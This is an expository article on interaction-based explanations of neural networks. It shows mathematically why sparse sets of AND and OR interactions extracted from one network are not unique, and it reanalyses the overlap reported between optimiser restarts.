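# Non-uniqueness of sparse interaction sets extracted from the same neural network

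## What are AND and OR interactions, and how do they reproduce a network's outputs?

Interaction-based explanation is a method from explainable AI, the field that tries to describe how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. It rewrites a network's output on one input, such as a sentence or a photograph, as a sum of numerical effects. Each effect belongs to a group of input variables, for example three words of the sentence or two patches of the photograph. A research group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University led by Quanshi Zhang has developed the method over many papers. The group has found that a few large effects usually account for nearly all of the sum, and it proposes treating these as the primitive patterns the network uses for inference. However, different ways of extracting the effects can produce different short lists for the same network and input, and these lists fit the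 outputs equally well.

### Masking

The method uses the network's outputs on masked samples of an input whose n variables form the set N. A masked sample keeps the variables in some subset T of N and replaces each of the others with a baseline value meant to carry no information. Each variable is either kept or masked, so one input has 2^n masked samples, including the fully masked one and the original. The network's output on the sample that keeps only the variables in T is written v(T).

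Ren, Li and colleagues first reported such short lists in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*. They initially set each variable's baseline value to its mean over all samples, then adjusted it within a small range because the choice of baseline affects the length of the list.

The choice of variables depends on the kind of input. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, worked with three kinds. For language models, they chose meaningful words and phrases by hand, and masked a phrase by replacing its embeddings (the vectors that represent its tokens) with a baseline embedding. For image classifiers, they divided an early layer's feature map into a five-by-five grid and used the ten blocks with the largest average activation as variables. They masked a block by filling it with a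 fixed baseline vector. For three-dimensional point clouds of motorbikes, they used parts such as the seat or the front wheel as variables, and masked a part by moving its points to the centre of the cloud.

Explanations use only about ten variables because each added variable doubles the number of network runs required. Ten variables require 1,024 runs, while all 25 blocks of the image grid would require more than 33 million. The rest of the input stays unmasked in every run, so the explanation covers only interactions among the chosen variables. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024) state this limit for their own experiments in *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs*.

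The output v(T) also has to be a single number. A classifier produces a probability for each class, so the usual choice is the log odds of the correct class, log(p/(1−p)), where p is that class's probability. For a language model, p is the probability of a particular next token. A value of zero means even odds, and the effects add up as log odds, not as probabilities.

### The two formulas

An AND interaction is a numerical effect that enters the output only when every variable in a group S is unmasked. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, use the sentence "sit down and take it easy" as an example. The words "take", "it" and "easy" together mean "calm down", which shifts a sentiment classifier's output. Masking any of the three words removes this shift.

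The size of the effect comes from a formula that John Harsanyi introduced into game theory in 1963, now known as the Harsanyi dividend:

$$I_{\text{and}}(S) = \sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|L|}\, v(L)$$

Here |S| is the number of variables in S, which the literature calls the order of the interaction. The alternating signs strip out whatever smaller groups already explain. For a single variable i the formula reduces to v({i}) − v(∅), the change in output when i alone appears on the fully masked sample. For a pair it gives v({i,j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅), which is what the two variables add together beyond the sum of what each adds alone. Larger groups continue the pattern. (Li and Zhang's note misprints v(S) for v(L) on the right-hand side. Taken literally, that version would make the effect of every non-empty group zero.)

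An OR interaction is an effect that enters the output when at least one variable in S is unmasked. Li and Zhang's example is a review that describes a film as "boring and disappointing". Either word alone is enough to make the review negative, so the effect vanishes only when both are masked. Its formula has the same alternating sum with a minus sign in front, and it runs over the variables that remain after L is taken away:

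$$I_{\text{or}}(S) = -\sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|L|}\, v(N \setminus L), \qquad S \neq \emptyset$$

For a single variable i, the OR interaction is v(N) − v(N∖{i}), the drop in output when only i is masked. The OR formula thus measures the effect of masking variables in the full sample, while the AND formula measures the effect of adding them to the fully masked sample. For the empty group, both formulas give the constant v(∅).

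A network with two variables is enough to see the difference. Let its output be 0 when both variables are masked and 1 in the other three cases: v(∅) = 0, v({1}) = 1, v({2}) = 1, v({1,2}) = 1. The AND formula gives

- I_and({1}) = 1 − 0 = 1
- I_and({2}) = 1 − 0 = 1
- I_and({1,2}) = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1

and the OR formula gives

- I_or({1}) = v({1,2}) − v({2}) = 0
- I_or({2}) = v({1,2}) − v({1}) = 0
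- I_or({1,2}) = −(1 − 1 − 1 + 0) = 1

| Variables kept | Network output | Sum of AND effects | Sum of OR effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {1} | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {2} | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {1,2} | 1 | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | 1 |

Both lists reproduce all four outputs. The OR list needs only one effect, while the AND list needs three, one of which is negative to correct for double counting. For a network that outputs 1 only when both variables are present, the AND list needs one effect and the OR list needs three.

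### Why the sums always come out right

The agreement in the table holds in general. For any network, any input and any choice of baseline values, the effects that a masked sample triggers add up to the network's output on that sample, and they do so on all 2^n samples at once. The literature calls this universal matching. For the AND list it reads

$$v(T) = \sum_{S \subseteq T} I_{\text{and}}(S)$$

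and the proof is short. Substitute the formula for I_and into the right-hand side and ask how often a given output v(L) turns up. It appears once for every group S that contains L and lies inside T, with a sign that flips each time S gains a variable. If L is smaller than T, the plus signs and minus signs are equal in number and cancel. Only v(T) itself survives.

For the OR list the statement is

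$$v(T) = v(\emptyset) + \sum_{S \cap T \neq \emptyset,\; S \neq \emptyset} I_{\text{or}}(S)$$

Chen and colleagues prove it with a longer counting argument of the same kind, but a shorter argument also works. An OR effect of size w applies unless every variable in S is masked, so it equals a constant w, minus w when all of S is masked. The subtracted part is an AND effect with "masked" and "unmasked" swapped. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2023) shows that the formulas agree with this: the OR effect of a group is its AND effect on the reversed masks, with the sign flipped. Whatever holds for AND lists therefore also holds for OR lists.

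*Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, in a long version first posted in 2021, proves that only one AND-only list can match all the outputs. The proof starts with the smallest group and works up by size. On the fully masked sample, only the empty group counts, so its effect must equal v(∅). On a sample that keeps one variable, the only unknown is that variable's own effect, so the output determines it. On a sample that keeps two variables, the only unknown is the pair's effect. At each larger size, the effects of all smaller groups are already known, so the output again determines the one remaining effect.

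Game theorists have a more compact way to put this. A unanimity game for a group T pays 1 to every coalition that contains T and 0 to all others, which is the on-off behaviour of an AND interaction. As *Polyhedral Methods for Cooperative Games* (2026) recalls, the unanimity games form a basis of the space of all games, and the Harsanyi dividends are a game's coordinates in that basis. A point has only one set of coordinates in a given basis. (The convention there sets the value of the empty coalition to zero; a network's v(∅) just adds a constant.)

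Li and Zhang state the corresponding result for OR interactions, which follows from reversing the masks. If two different OR-only lists matched the same outputs, flipping their signs and reversing the masks would produce two different AND-only lists for the reversed outputs, but only one AND-only list can match those outputs.

None of these proofs uses any property of neural networks. A table of 2^n random numbers also has exactly one AND list and exactly one OR list, each of which matches it perfectly, so a perfect match is not evidence that a network works by AND or OR patterns. Any such evidence would have to come from another property of the lists, and the Shanghai group points to their length. A random table would normally need nearly all of its 2^n effects, whereas trained networks seem to need few.

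### Why mix the two types?

Two unique lists are already available, but Li and Zhang want a third that is more concise. They treat the network's output as a mixture of AND and OR relationships and look for the combination that explains it with the fewest substantial effects.

Using both AND and OR effects can make the list much shorter. The two-variable example needed three AND effects to express one OR. An OR over k variables needs 2^k − 1 AND effects, all of the same size and with signs that depend on their order, so five variables take 31 and ten take 1,023. A single AND relationship creates the same problem for an OR-only list. If a network's output is the sum of an AND over five variables and an OR over five others, the AND-only and OR-only lists each have 32 effects, while a mixed list has two.

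Zhou and colleagues took the same step while trying to extract patterns of stones from KataGo, an open-source program that has beaten top human players at Go, and show those patterns to human players. They added OR interactions to the original AND ones because they judged that the logic of Go is more complex than that of most other applications. They analysed ten stones at a time, five white and five black, and found that 80 to 85 per cent of the interactions had negligible effects. Li and Zhang summarise techniques from this work in their note.

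To obtain a mixed list of AND and OR interactions, one divides each masked output v(T) into two parts, then applies the AND formula to the first and the OR formula to the second. Li and Zhang use an optimiser to choose the division that minimises the sum of the absolute values of all effects, known as the L1 penalty. They also offer a variant that allows a small mismatch with the outputs to get a shorter list. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses this procedure to study how language models respond to changes in wording.

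### How short the lists are

Before anyone added OR interactions, Ren, Li and colleagues found that between 10 and 100 AND interactions were enough to approximate the outputs of most of the networks they tried. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2024) then proved that the AND list must be sparse under three conditions: the network has no interactions above a certain order, its average confidence rises as more of the input becomes visible, and that confidence does not fall too far on masked samples. These conditions concern how the network behaves under masking, whatever its architecture. They also help explain the contrast with a random table, whose entries would not generally be expected to rise smoothly as variables reappear.

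Zhang, Ren and Lou (August 2026) report the widest measurements, using mixed lists of AND and OR effects. They tested the image classifiers VGG-16 and three sizes of ResNet on one image from each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. They tested the language models Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion parameters), distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, and Phi-4 on 100 sentences about topics from monetary policy to public health. They also tested PointNet, a network for point clouds, on 100 motorbikes. With ten variables, a mixed list has 2^11 = 2,048 possible effects, half of them AND and half OR. PointNet had nine variables, so its list had 1,024.

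An interaction counted as salient if its effect exceeded 2 per cent of the average difference between the output on the full input and the output on the fully masked one. The average sample had between 10.2 and 79.1 salient interactions, depending on the model, which was under 8 per cent of the available effects for every model. The number stayed fairly stable from the smallest networks to the largest, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that sparsity does not come from model size.

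They then kept only the 100 largest effects for each sample and compared the resulting sums with the network's outputs on all masked samples. The R² was 0.997 ± 0.002 across models, where 1 would mean the sums account for all the variation in the outputs.

The high R² shows that 100 effects can reproduce about a thousand masked outputs (512 for PointNet) with little loss. It does not measure how well the salient interactions fit on their own, because 100 is more than the average number of salient effects in any of the models. Zhang and colleagues also add a constant to each sample's sum to make up for the effects they dropped, and they test the fit on the same masked outputs from which they extracted the effects. The R² is a good measure of compression, but it gives no reason to prefer this list of effects over another of the same length that compresses the outputs just as well.

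If a list contains only AND interactions or only OR interactions, no other list of the same type can match the network's outputs exactly, because the 2^n outputs determine all 2^n effects. A mixed list has twice as many effects but the same number of outputs, so it may not be unique.

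## Why can several equally sparse sets fit the same outputs?

With ten variables, a mixed list has 2,048 unknown effects but only 1,024 outputs to determine them. Choosing one set of effects therefore requires a criterion beyond matching the network's outputs.

### One free number for every masked sample

Li and Zhang and Chen and colleagues write the division of each masked output into an AND part and an OR part in the same way:

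$$v_{\text{and}}(T) = \tfrac{1}{2}v(T) + \gamma_T, \qquad v_{\text{or}}(T) = \tfrac{1}{2}v(T) - \gamma_T$$

The number γ_T can take any value, and each masked sample has its own.

Every choice of γ fits the network exactly. Universal matching holds for any table of numbers, so the AND effects add up to v_and(T) on every masked sample and the OR effects add up to v_or(T). Adding the two parts cancels γ_T and leaves v(T). Chen and colleagues note that the fit remains exact even if the optimiser stops before finding the best γ. A perfect fit therefore cannot be used to distinguish one list from another or to detect a poor optimisation.

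The two-variable network from the previous section, which outputs 0 when both variables are masked and 1 otherwise, shows how much γ can change.

| Choice of γ | AND effects | OR effects | Sum of absolute sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = ½v | {1}: 1, {2}: 1, {1,2}: −1 | none | 3 |
| γ = 0 | {1}: ½, {2}: ½, {1,2}: −½ | {1,2}: ½ | 2 |
| γ = −½v | none | {1,2}: 1 | 1 |

The top row is the AND-only list, the bottom row is the OR-only list, and γ = 0 gives the average of the two. Li and Zhang usually start their optimiser at γ = 0. This convention makes a run easier to repeat, but it is not evidence about the network.

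Most choices of γ give long lists. Changing a single γ_T alters the AND effect of every group that contains T, and the OR effect of every group that contains all the variables masked in T. If T keeps five of ten variables, this changes 32 AND effects and 32 OR effects. To get a short list, all 1,024 values of γ must be chosen jointly so that most effects are zero.

### A toy function with two readings

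Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a function of five variables. Let x_i be 1 when variable i is unmasked and 0 when it is masked, and write ∧ for AND and ∨ for OR:

$$f = (x_4 \vee x_5) + (x_3 \wedge x_4) + (x_2 \wedge x_3) + (x_1 \wedge x_2 \wedge x_3)$$

Read directly, f has four effects, each of size 1: AND effects for {1,2,3}, {2,3} and {3,4}, and an OR effect for {4,5}. But, as in the two-variable network, three AND effects can replace the OR:

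$$x_4 \vee x_5 = x_4 + x_5 - (x_4 \wedge x_5)$$

Substituting this gives a second list with six AND effects and no OR effects. The AND effects are the three from before plus {4}, {5} and {4,5}, and the effect for {4,5} is negative. Both lists match f on all 32 masked samples.

Here there is a natural answer to which reading is the original because someone wrote the function down, but a trained network comes with no such formula. Chen and colleagues conclude that the ambiguity is unavoidable in real networks, so they apply Occam's razor and prefer the sparsest list that fits.

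### What the L1 penalty can settle

Both papers look for a sparse list by choosing the γ that minimises the L1 penalty. Directly minimising the number of non-zero effects is a hard search problem. The L1 penalty is the usual substitute because it is much easier to minimise and tends to push small effects to exactly zero.

The penalty has a floor that follows from simple arithmetic. On the full input nothing is masked, so every AND interaction and every OR interaction is triggered. All the effects of non-empty groups therefore add up to v(N) − v(∅), whatever γ is. A sum of absolute values is never smaller than the absolute value of the sum, which gives

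$$\sum_{S \neq \emptyset} \big(|I_{\text{and}}(S)| + |I_{\text{or}}(S)|\big) \;\geq\; |v(N) - v(\emptyset)|$$

(Li and Zhang also count the empty group's effects. These add at least |v(∅)| for every list, so they do not help to choose between lists.)

The two sides are equal exactly when no two effects have opposite signs. Any exact list whose effects are all positive, or all negative, therefore has the lowest possible penalty, regardless of how many effects it has or which groups they belong to.

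For the toy function, v(N) − v(∅) = 4, which is the minimum possible penalty. The four-effect list reaches this minimum. The six-effect list has a penalty of 6 because its positive effects have to offset its negative one.

No other list reaches the floor for this function. Any list that did would need all its effects to be zero or positive. When only variable 1 is unmasked, f is 0, so every effect triggered on that sample must be zero. That removes the effects of {1} and every OR effect whose group contains variable 1. The same argument applies to variables 2 and 3, so the only OR effects left are those of {4}, {5} and {4,5}. f is 1 when only variable 4 is unmasked, when only variable 5 is, and when only those two are. Unmasking variable 5 after variable 4 therefore adds nothing, which rules out any positive effect for {5} alone and any AND effect for {4,5}. Swapping the two variables rules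 out an effect for {4} alone. The OR effect of {4,5} must then be 1, and only one list of AND effects can explain the rest of f.

L1 recovers the intended reading of the toy function because describing an OR with only AND terms requires a negative correction, which L1 penalizes. Other functions have two readings that need no corrections.

### Ties that it cannot settle

The simplest tie involves one variable. An AND interaction over {i} and an OR interaction over {i} are the same function, because both are triggered when variable i is unmasked. An effect of size 1 can therefore be assigned to either one or split between them without changing the fit or the penalty. This tie is only a matter of labelling, and merging the two effects removes it. If they aren't merged, a comparison that keeps separate AND and OR lists will count the same effect as a disagreement.

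Ties between genuinely different interactions start with two variables:

$$x_1 + x_2 = (x_1 \wedge x_2) + (x_1 \vee x_2)$$

| Variables kept | x₁ + x₂ | (x₁∧x₂) + (x₁∨x₂) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| {1} | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| {2} | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| {1,2} | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

Each side has two effects of size 1 and a penalty of 2, which is the minimum. The two sides share no interactions. On the left, the variables contribute independently, while on the right neither variable has an effect of its own and the two effects come from patterns that involve both variables.

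A larger tie uses three variables:

$$x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + (x_1 \wedge x_2 \wedge x_3) = (x_1 \vee x_2 \vee x_3) + (x_1 \wedge x_2) + (x_1 \wedge x_3) + (x_2 \wedge x_3)$$

Both sides treat the three variables alike, so only the number of unmasked variables matters, and four rows cover all eight masked samples.

| Number kept | Left: single variables + triple AND | Right: triple OR + pairwise ANDs |
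|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| 2 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 3 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 1 + 3 = 4 |

Each side has four effects and a penalty of 4, and again they share no interaction.

Both identities come from the inclusion-exclusion rule, which writes an OR over k variables as the sum of the ANDs over all groups with an odd number of variables, minus the ANDs over all non-empty groups with an even number. Moving the negative terms to the other side gives an equation with only positive effects, in which the OR plus the even-sized ANDs equals the odd-sized ANDs. Each side has 2^(k−1) effects of size 1. There is one such exchange for every non-empty group of variables, and the exchange for a single variable is the relabelling above. These exchanges, together with shifting the constant v(∅) between the two empty groups, account for all the freedom in γ, so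 any two exact lists for the same outputs differ by some combination of these exchanges and that shift.

The number of ties grows quickly. Suppose a network adds up ten variables, each worth 1. The obvious list has ten effects, one per variable. But any two variables' separate effects can be replaced with an AND and an OR over the pair, and the same can be done with further pairs from the remaining variables. There are 9,496 ways to divide ten variables into pairs and singles (including the one with no pairs), and each gives a different list of ten effects with a penalty of 10. All but one of these lists contain supposed patterns between variables that don't interact in the network.

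The two lists have the same number of effects only because the variables have equal weights. If variable 1 has weight 1 and variable 2 has weight 0.8, the exchange can move only 0.8 from each. This leaves 0.2 on variable 1 and creates an AND effect and an OR effect of 0.8 each, so two effects become three. The separate effects are then sparser by count, but the L1 penalty is 1.8 for both lists.

These exchanges matter for studies that track individual interactions. In *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extract AND and OR interactions before and after removing some of a network's parameters. They treat the interactions as the network's primitive inference patterns and expect about 50 to 150 per input. An interaction counts as preserved if it appears in both lists with the same sign, and otherwise as removed. If the two extractions returned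 different solutions to the two-variable tie, this rule would count two interactions as removed and two as newly emerged, even if pruning had changed no masked outputs. The tie is not evidence that this happened in their experiments, but the rule alone does not distinguish such a switch from a real change in the network.

### A flat bottom, not many valleys

Chen and colleagues ran the L1 extraction on one network and one sentence from two different starting values of γ, and got two lists with only limited overlap. They describe the results as two local minima with similar penalties. The mathematics of the problem rules out what this description suggests, that there are many separate minima and the optimiser gets stuck in the nearest one.

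Li and Zhang's matrix notation makes the reason easy to see. Let A be the matrix that turns a table of outputs into AND effects, and O the matrix that does the same for OR effects. The problem is to minimise

$$\|A(\tfrac{1}{2}v + \gamma)\|_1 + \|O(\tfrac{1}{2}v - \gamma)\|_1$$

over γ, where the double bars with a subscript 1 mean the sum of absolute values. Each effect is a constant plus a weighted sum of the γ values. The absolute value of such an expression is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph, and a sum of convex functions is convex too.

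Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, because if a lower point existed, moving towards it would immediately lower the function's value. But more than one value of γ can reach the minimum, and if two do, so does every weighted average of them.

There are therefore only two ways for a pair of runs to end in different places. Either both reached the flat bottom at different points, with exactly equal penalties, or at least one stopped too early. Similar but unequal penalties point to the second explanation. Averaging the two γ vectors gives a simple check. If both runs reached the minimum, the average has the same penalty as each of them. If the average has a lower penalty than both, neither run had finished. (Allowing small mismatches with the outputs, as both papers do in some versions, does not affect this argument, since fixed bounds on the mismatches keep the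 problem convex.)

With two variables, one can work out the flat bottom completely. Let v(∅) = 0 and write v₁, v₂ and v₁₂ for the outputs with variable 1, variable 2 and both unmasked. After merging the duplicate single-variable effects, only one free number remains. Call it t, the size of the OR effect. The other effects follow from it: v₁ − t for variable 1, v₂ − t for variable 2, and v₁₂ − v₁ − v₂ + t for the AND. The penalty is

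$$|t| + |t - v_1| + |t - v_2| + |t - (v_1 + v_2 - v_{12})|$$

This is the total distance from t to the four points 0, v₁, v₂ and v₁ + v₂ − v₁₂ on the number line. Any t between the middle two points minimises it, because any such t is a median of the four. The minimiser is unique only if the middle two points coincide. They coincide for a pure AND and for a pure OR, but would almost never coincide for two-variable outputs chosen at random.

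Take v₁ = 1, v₂ = 0.8 and v₁₂ = 1.5. The four points are 0, 0.3, 0.8 and 1, so every t from 0.3 to 0.8 gives the minimum penalty. The two ends of that range look like this:

| Effect | t = 0.3 | t = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Variable 1 alone | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Variable 2 alone | 0.5 | 0 |
| AND of {1,2} | 0 | 0.5 |
| OR of {1,2} | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Penalty | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Both lists have three effects and fit the outputs exactly. One includes an effect of variable 2 on its own, which the other replaces with an AND interaction. These outputs have no special symmetry, so ties do not depend on neat numbers like those in the identities above. With more variables, the exchanges overlap and constrain each other, which is why the toy function can have a single minimiser.

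Points in the middle of a flat bottom tend to have more non-zero effects than points at its corners. At t = 0.5 in this example, all four effects are non-zero. The sum of ten variables is a more extreme case. Applying the two-variable exchange to all 45 pairs, by 0.1 each, leaves 0.1 on every single variable and puts 0.1 on the AND and the OR of every pair. The resulting list of 100 effects fits exactly and has a penalty of 10, the same as the list with ten effects of size 1. So a method can reach the true L1 minimum and still return a list ten times longer than necessary. The simplex method for linear programs stops at corners, while gradient-based methods can stop anywhere on the flat bottom.

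### When is an L1 solution unique?

Statisticians have studied this question for decades because the same penalty appears in regression. The lasso, a standard method for choosing a few predictors from many, minimises the squared error of a linear model plus a multiple of the L1 penalty. Basis pursuit minimises the L1 penalty subject to an exact fit. Li and Zhang call their objective a Lasso loss, but its basic version requires an exact fit, so it is a basis pursuit problem.

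Interactions can be put in this form using a table with one row for each masked sample and one column for each interaction. An entry is 1 if the sample triggers the interaction and 0 otherwise. The constant for the fully masked sample does not affect the ties between non-empty groups, so one can subtract it and omit that row. Ten variables then give 1,023 rows and 2,046 columns, or 2,036 columns after merging the ten pairs of identical single-variable columns.

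The lasso can have a unique solution even when a table has more columns than rows. *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (Tibshirani, 2012) shows that the solution is unique for every set of outputs if the columns are in general position. Roughly, this means that no column, or its negative, is a weighted sum of a limited number of other columns (again up to sign) with weights that add up to 1. If the entries come from a continuous probability distribution, the condition holds with probability one, however many columns there are. Tibshirani therefore locates the risk of multiple solutions in tables with discrete entries or with columns computed from other columns, and an interaction table has both.

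Duplicate columns break the condition most directly, because one column equals the other with a weight of 1. *The Geometry of Uniqueness, Sparsity and Clustering in Penalized Estimation* (Schneider and Tardivel, 2020) gives the example of a table with a single row, (1 1). An exact fit only requires the two coefficients to add up to the output, so for any non-zero output there is a line segment of solutions with the same penalty. With the row (1 2), the solution is unique because the second column achieves the same fit with a coefficient half as large. The AND and OR columns of a single variable are a (1 1) case, so neither gives a lower penalty than the other.

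Merging the duplicates does not repair the condition. The two-variable identity can be rearranged as

$$x_1 = (x_1 \wedge x_2) + (x_1 \vee x_2) - x_2$$

and the weights 1, 1 and −1 add up to 1. This is no coincidence. Every interaction is triggered on the full input, so that row of the table consists entirely of ones. Whenever one column is a weighted sum of others, that row forces the weights to add up to 1. And since there are 2,036 distinct columns but only 1,023 rows, some columns must be weighted sums of others.

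Schneider and Tardivel give an exact criterion for basis pursuit that leads to the same conclusion. It uses a cube with one dimension per column of the table and coordinates from −1 to 1. Some set of outputs has more than one solution if and only if the space spanned by the table's rows touches a face of this cube whose codimension (the number of dimensions of the whole space minus those of the face) is greater than the table's rank. A row of ones is a corner of the cube. A corner has no dimensions, so its codimension here is 2,036, which is greater than the rank of 1,023. Some outputs therefore have tied solutions. Schneider and Tardivel also prove that almost every table, in the sense of volume, allows no ties, but they warn that this is no guarantee in practice, since tables filled with 1 and −1 always allow ties when they have more columns than rows.

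That criterion concerns the table, but the toy function shows that particular outputs can still have a unique solution. *Necessary and sufficient conditions of solution uniqueness in $\ell_1$ minimization* (Zhang, Yin and Cheng, 2012) gives a test for whether a minimiser is unique. Applied to a list of interactions, the test gives each masked sample a weight, positive or negative, and adds up the weights of the samples that trigger each interaction. Some choice of weights must make this total 1 for every listed interaction with a positive effect, −1 for every listed interaction with a negative effect, and strictly between −1 and 1 for every interaction not in the list. The columns of the listed interactions must also be linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others). If both conditions hold, the list is the only minimiser. If either condition fails, there are infinitely many.

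For a pure OR over two variables, we can put a weight of ½ on the sample that keeps only variable 1, ½ on the sample that keeps only variable 2, and 0 on the sample that keeps both. The OR then gets a total of 1, each single variable gets ½, and the AND gets 0, so the OR list is unique.

For any number of variables, a list that minimises the penalty fails the same test if it has effects of the same sign for two single variables, i and j. Suppose both effects are positive. The test then requires a total of 1 for each variable. By the two-variable identity, the totals for the AND and the OR of {i,j} must add up to 2, and since no total may exceed 1, both equal 1. The test requires totals strictly below 1 for interactions outside the list, so both the AND and the OR would have to be in it. But the list would then contain four linearly dependent columns, which the test forbids. The same reasoning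 applies to two negative effects.

A list with two single-variable effects of the same sign is never the only L1 minimiser, even after merging duplicates. Moving an amount equal to the smaller effect from both variables to the AND and the OR of the pair leaves the penalty unchanged. If both effects were above the threshold for a salient interaction, the new list has a salient AND and a salient OR for the pair, and at least one of the single-variable effects has disappeared. Whether this applies is easy to see from an extracted list. It probably applies to many ordinary inputs, such as a film review with two separately favourable words, if the L1 list gives each word a positive effect of its own.

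Zhang, Yin and Cheng also mention older conditions that are sufficient but not necessary for uniqueness. One uses the spark of a table, which is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. If two different lists with k effects each fit the same outputs, subtracting one from the other gives a dependency among at most 2k columns. So if a list that fits the outputs has fewer effects than half the spark, no other list of equal or shorter length fits them. Duplicate columns lower the spark to 2, and the condition then covers no list with any effects. Merging the duplicates raises the spark to 4, because of the two-variable identity, but the condition still covers only lists with a single effect. The extracted lists described in the previous section have tens of salient interactions, far more than the condition allows.

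### What all the minimisers have in common

Tibshirani shows that all lasso solutions for the same problem have equal L1 penalties and never give the same column opposite signs. Signs also can't conflict between exact fits that have the minimum penalty. If two such lists gave an interaction opposite signs, the effects would partly cancel when the lists were averaged, and the average would have a lower penalty than the minimum. So if two extracted lists disagree about the sign of an interaction, at least one of them is not an L1 minimiser.

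Solutions can differ in which columns have non-zero coefficients. Tibshirani constructs a regression with ten predictors in which the fourth is the average of the second and third. Two algorithms return different solutions, one using four predictors and the other three. He then uses linear programming to find the smallest and largest coefficient each predictor can have across all solutions. The fourth predictor's coefficient can be anything from 0 to about 1.25, and the third's from 0 to about 0.62. He calls these two predictors dispensable because each has a coefficient of zero in some solution. The second predictor is indispensable, even though it is linearly dependent on the other two, because its coefficient ranges from about 0.25 to 0.87 and is never zero.

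The same calculation applies to interactions. In the example with outputs 1, 0.8 and 1.5, the OR effect ranges from 0.3 to 0.8 and the effect of variable 1 from 0.2 to 0.7, so every minimiser includes both. The effect of variable 2 and the AND effect each range from 0 to 0.5 and always sum to 0.5, so a minimiser can leave out either one but not both. Tibshirani finds the same behaviour in the third and fourth predictors of his regression. Reporting these ranges would give a reader more information than any single list, but it requires solving two linear programs per interaction.

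The elastic net, a variant of the lasso, forces a unique answer by adding a small penalty on the squares of the coefficients. This makes the objective strictly convex, so it has only one minimum. Tibshirani shows that as the extra penalty shrinks to zero, the answer almost always approaches the lasso solution with the smallest sum of squares, which also has the most non-zero coefficients. A squared penalty tends to favour longer interaction lists too. For the function that adds up ten variables, ten effects of size 1 have a sum of squares of 10, while a hundred effects of size 0.1 have one of 1. The penalty would break the tie in favour of the longer list, in which 90 of the 100 effects belong to pairs of variables that the function never combines.

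## How different are the sets extracted from the same network in experiments?

Two equally sparse lists can fit the same outputs, but we cannot tell from the mathematics how much such lists differ for real networks. The direct evidence comes from one small experiment, in which Chen and colleagues extracted interactions twice from the same network, changing only the starting values of γ.

### Two runs on the same network

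The experiment used BERT-base and BERT-large, two sizes of a language model from Google. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned both on SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews, to classify each sentence as positive or negative. The two networks reached accuracies of 91.32 and 93.26 per cent.

For each run, Chen and colleagues drew the starting values of γ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then minimised the L1 penalty. They kept the 100 AND interactions and the 100 OR interactions with the largest absolute effects. The overlap is the share of the first run's list that also appears in the second run's list of the same type. Two interactions match if they involve the same group of variables, even if their effects differ in size or sign.

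| Network | Overlap of AND lists | Overlap of OR lists |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 10.90% | 16.18% |
| BERT-large | 17.84% | 20.90% |

Chen and colleagues summarise the result as "only 21% overlap", but that is the highest of the four values. The average is about 16%.

The overlap figures must be averages over several comparisons, although Chen and colleagues describe the experiment as if it used a single sentence. Two lists of 100 interactions can share only a whole number of them, so a single comparison could not give a figure like 10.90 per cent. All four figures exactly fit an average over 50 comparisons. Chen and colleagues do not report how much the overlap varied between comparisons.

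### What chance would give

Two lists of 100 interactions will share some by chance, even if they are unrelated. How many they share depends on the number of possible groups of variables, and therefore on the number of variables.

| Variables | Possible groups | Expected overlap of two random lists of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 39.1% |
| 9 | 512 | 19.5% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 9.8% |

Chen and colleagues used eight to ten variables per input across their experiments. For SST-2 sentences with more than ten meaningful tokens, they picked ten at random, leaving out words such as pronouns. They do not state how many variables they used in the restart experiment, but ten is the most plausible number given the overlaps. With eight variables, all four overlaps would be far below chance. With nine, both BERT-base overlaps would still be below chance.

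If the number was ten, the two AND lists for BERT-base shared about one more interaction than two random lists would, and the two OR lists for BERT-large shared about 11 more. The result is worse for the method than "21% overlap" suggests, because random lists would produce nearly half of that overlap.

The random-list baseline may be too low because it treats all groups as equally likely, while random starting values affect larger groups more. An effect of order k contains a signed sum of 2^k values of γ, so a random start gives it a standard deviation of 2^(k/2), which is 1.4 for a single variable and 32 for the group of all ten. Before any optimisation, the largest effects in both runs therefore belong mostly to large groups. If the network's outputs are ignored, the top 100 AND interactions from two such starts overlap by about 28 per cent on average.

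All four measured overlaps lie between 9.8 and 28 per cent. Noise alone could produce any of them, depending on how it is spread across the interaction orders. These overlaps therefore give little evidence of real agreement between runs, although they do not rule it out.

### Do the runs disagree about strong effects?

The lists compared in the restart experiment may contain many weak effects. Each run contributed its top 100 interactions of each type, or 200 in total. That is more than twice the highest average number of salient interactions that Zhang and colleagues found for any model, and above the range that Li and colleagues expect. Neither figure comes from the two BERT networks in this experiment, but if similar numbers apply to them, a large part of each list consists of effects too small to count as salient.

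Another of Chen and colleagues' examples suggests the same. For a review of the film *The Ring*, they show the 50 strongest interactions of both types from each BERT network. The effects already fall from about 1.5 to about 0.1 within these lists, and the restart lists are four times as long.

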